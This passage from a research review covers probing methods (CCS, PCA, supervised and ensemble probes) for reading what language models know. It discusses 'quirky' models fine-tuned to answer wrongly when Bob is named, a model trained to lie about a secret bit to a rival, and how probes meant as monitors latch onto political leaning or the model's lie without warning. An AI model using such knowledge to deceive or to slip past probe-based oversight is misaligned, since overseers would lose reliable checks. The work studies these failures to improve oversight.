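G is the set of scores for mathematics, P is the set for political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Relative confidence is 100% if every political claim gets the average mathematics score. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, because the method's confidence is then the same for politics as for mathematics.

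Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 60%. CCS failed by largely separating mathematics from politics. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and their averages are four standard deviations apart, relative confidence is only 10%. Bootstrapping also failed, because it treated the political claims as ordinary facts and ended up labelling all the liberal ones correct.

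The answer format may be partly responsible. CCS penalizes a probe for giving both answers a probability of 0.5, even when that is the most sensible response. Prompting methods compare the probabilities of two words, neither of which means "this has no correct answer". When the researchers labeled political claims as indeterminate, a supervised probe gave much better scores, so the activations contained enough information to separate questions that have a correct answer from those that don't.

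Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political values is artificial. The sharp difference between the two subjects probably made CCS's mistake more likely. A more realistic dataset would have answerable and unanswerable questions about the same subject. That might prevent this mistake, but nothing about the change would make the methods less confident.

### Using easy labels to choose among salient features

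An unsupervised method finds features that are salient in the hard data, but they may have nothing to do with truth. An easy-to-hard probe learns about truth from labels on easy data, but may not work on harder questions. One of the researchers' two ideas for making the methods more reliable was to combine them. They trained a single probe on both sets of data, adding the CCS loss on the hard data to an ordinary supervised loss on the easy data.

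The other idea was to use many probes, in case one of the less salient directions was the right one. An ensemble combined the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. In one version, each probe got a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the ensemble so far. In another, probes that did better on the labelled easy task got more weight, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

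In the political test, every method except ensembles of PCA directions produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. These ensembles still picked up toxicity when the task was to find sexually explicit comments. The combined methods sometimes did better than the originals, but none was reliable across all the tests. The results are still evidence that the right feature can be present among the less salient ones, and that a few easy labels may help to find it.

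Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping instead of ICM, so we don't know how well ICM would work on these datasets. They also did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training.

### Recovering answers that a model does not give

The strongest evidence in favour of probes comes from models that researchers trained to make mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 25 + 31 = 66.

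The researchers trained probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. They took the AUROC expected from Bob's answers as a floor and the AUROC expected from Alice's as a ceiling, and measured how much of the gap the probes closed. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, closed 89% of it. When this probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it closed 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The models therefore still represented many of the correct answers when they had learned to give wrong ones.

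In the harder test, CCS and PCA each closed 54% of the gap when they also trained on Alice's easy questions. But an unsupervised method should be able to train directly on questions nobody can label. When the training data included all of Alice's and Bob's questions, CCS closed only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%, possibly because the names Alice and Bob then had the same effect as "Banana" and "Shed".

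Varying the prompt wording caused similar problems. For methods trained on Alice's easy questions with Mistral 7B, mixing many prompt styles cut CCS's result from 67% to −1% and PCA's from 59% to 6%. The best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%. CCS and PCA recovered to 52% and 64% when every prompt, whatever its style, ended by asking whether a clearly marked statement was factually correct.

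One advantage of CCS and PCA was that they rarely switched to predicting Bob's mistakes, whereas supervised probes sometimes did, especially in the later layers. Mallen and colleagues suggest building supervised probes with the same advantage.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why a probe trained on truthful answers may switch. He trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or predict that answer.

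The difference appears only in conversations with a rival, where the probe at the model's last layer had an AUROC of 0.006, ranking almost every true bit the wrong way round. With only two possible answers, a probe that predicts the model's lie almost perfectly would be expected to get this score. A probe trained on labelled conversations of both kinds scored 1.000, so the activations still contained the true bit. However, this second probe had seen about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out.

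Jayabahu's result is a reason for caution about the quirky models, since probes trained on Alice's answers face the same ambiguity. It does not overturn the earlier finding, because Mallen and colleagues tested their probes on Bob's questions and found that most tracked the truth, especially in the middle layers. In several of Jayabahu's models, probes trained only with the ally also ranked the true bits perfectly in earlier layers. But both experiments needed the correct answers in the untruthful cases to tell which layers worked.

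### Failing without warning

Developers can check an ordinary classifier's verdicts against correct answers, but unsupervised methods are meant for questions where nobody has those answers. A method that found the wrong feature would still return a confident verdict on every case. In a talk on the DeepMind paper, Varma said that labels are missing in the higher-risk cases, because it is easier to measure how well a strong AI system performs than to learn how it does so. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice.

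A low CCS loss can't replace an answer key, because a probe for any yes-or-no property can achieve it. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their answers are correct. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would, and both can pick up the same distracting feature.

Checking the method on easy questions helps but can mislead. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under the same system prompt. Both had learned from conversations with an ally, the first under that prompt and the second under a different one. Both were right every time on new conversations with an ally, but with a rival, the first probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986. A supervisor who could check only the truthful conversations would have had no reason to prefer the second probe.

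Farquhar and colleagues' experiments offer one test that works without an answer key. A supervisor can add an opinion to a question, then replace it with the opposite opinion and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, just as when a judge changes its choice because two replies have swapped places. The test can reveal only distractions that someone has thought to insert, so a method that ignores a professor's opinion may still be sorting statements by their politics.
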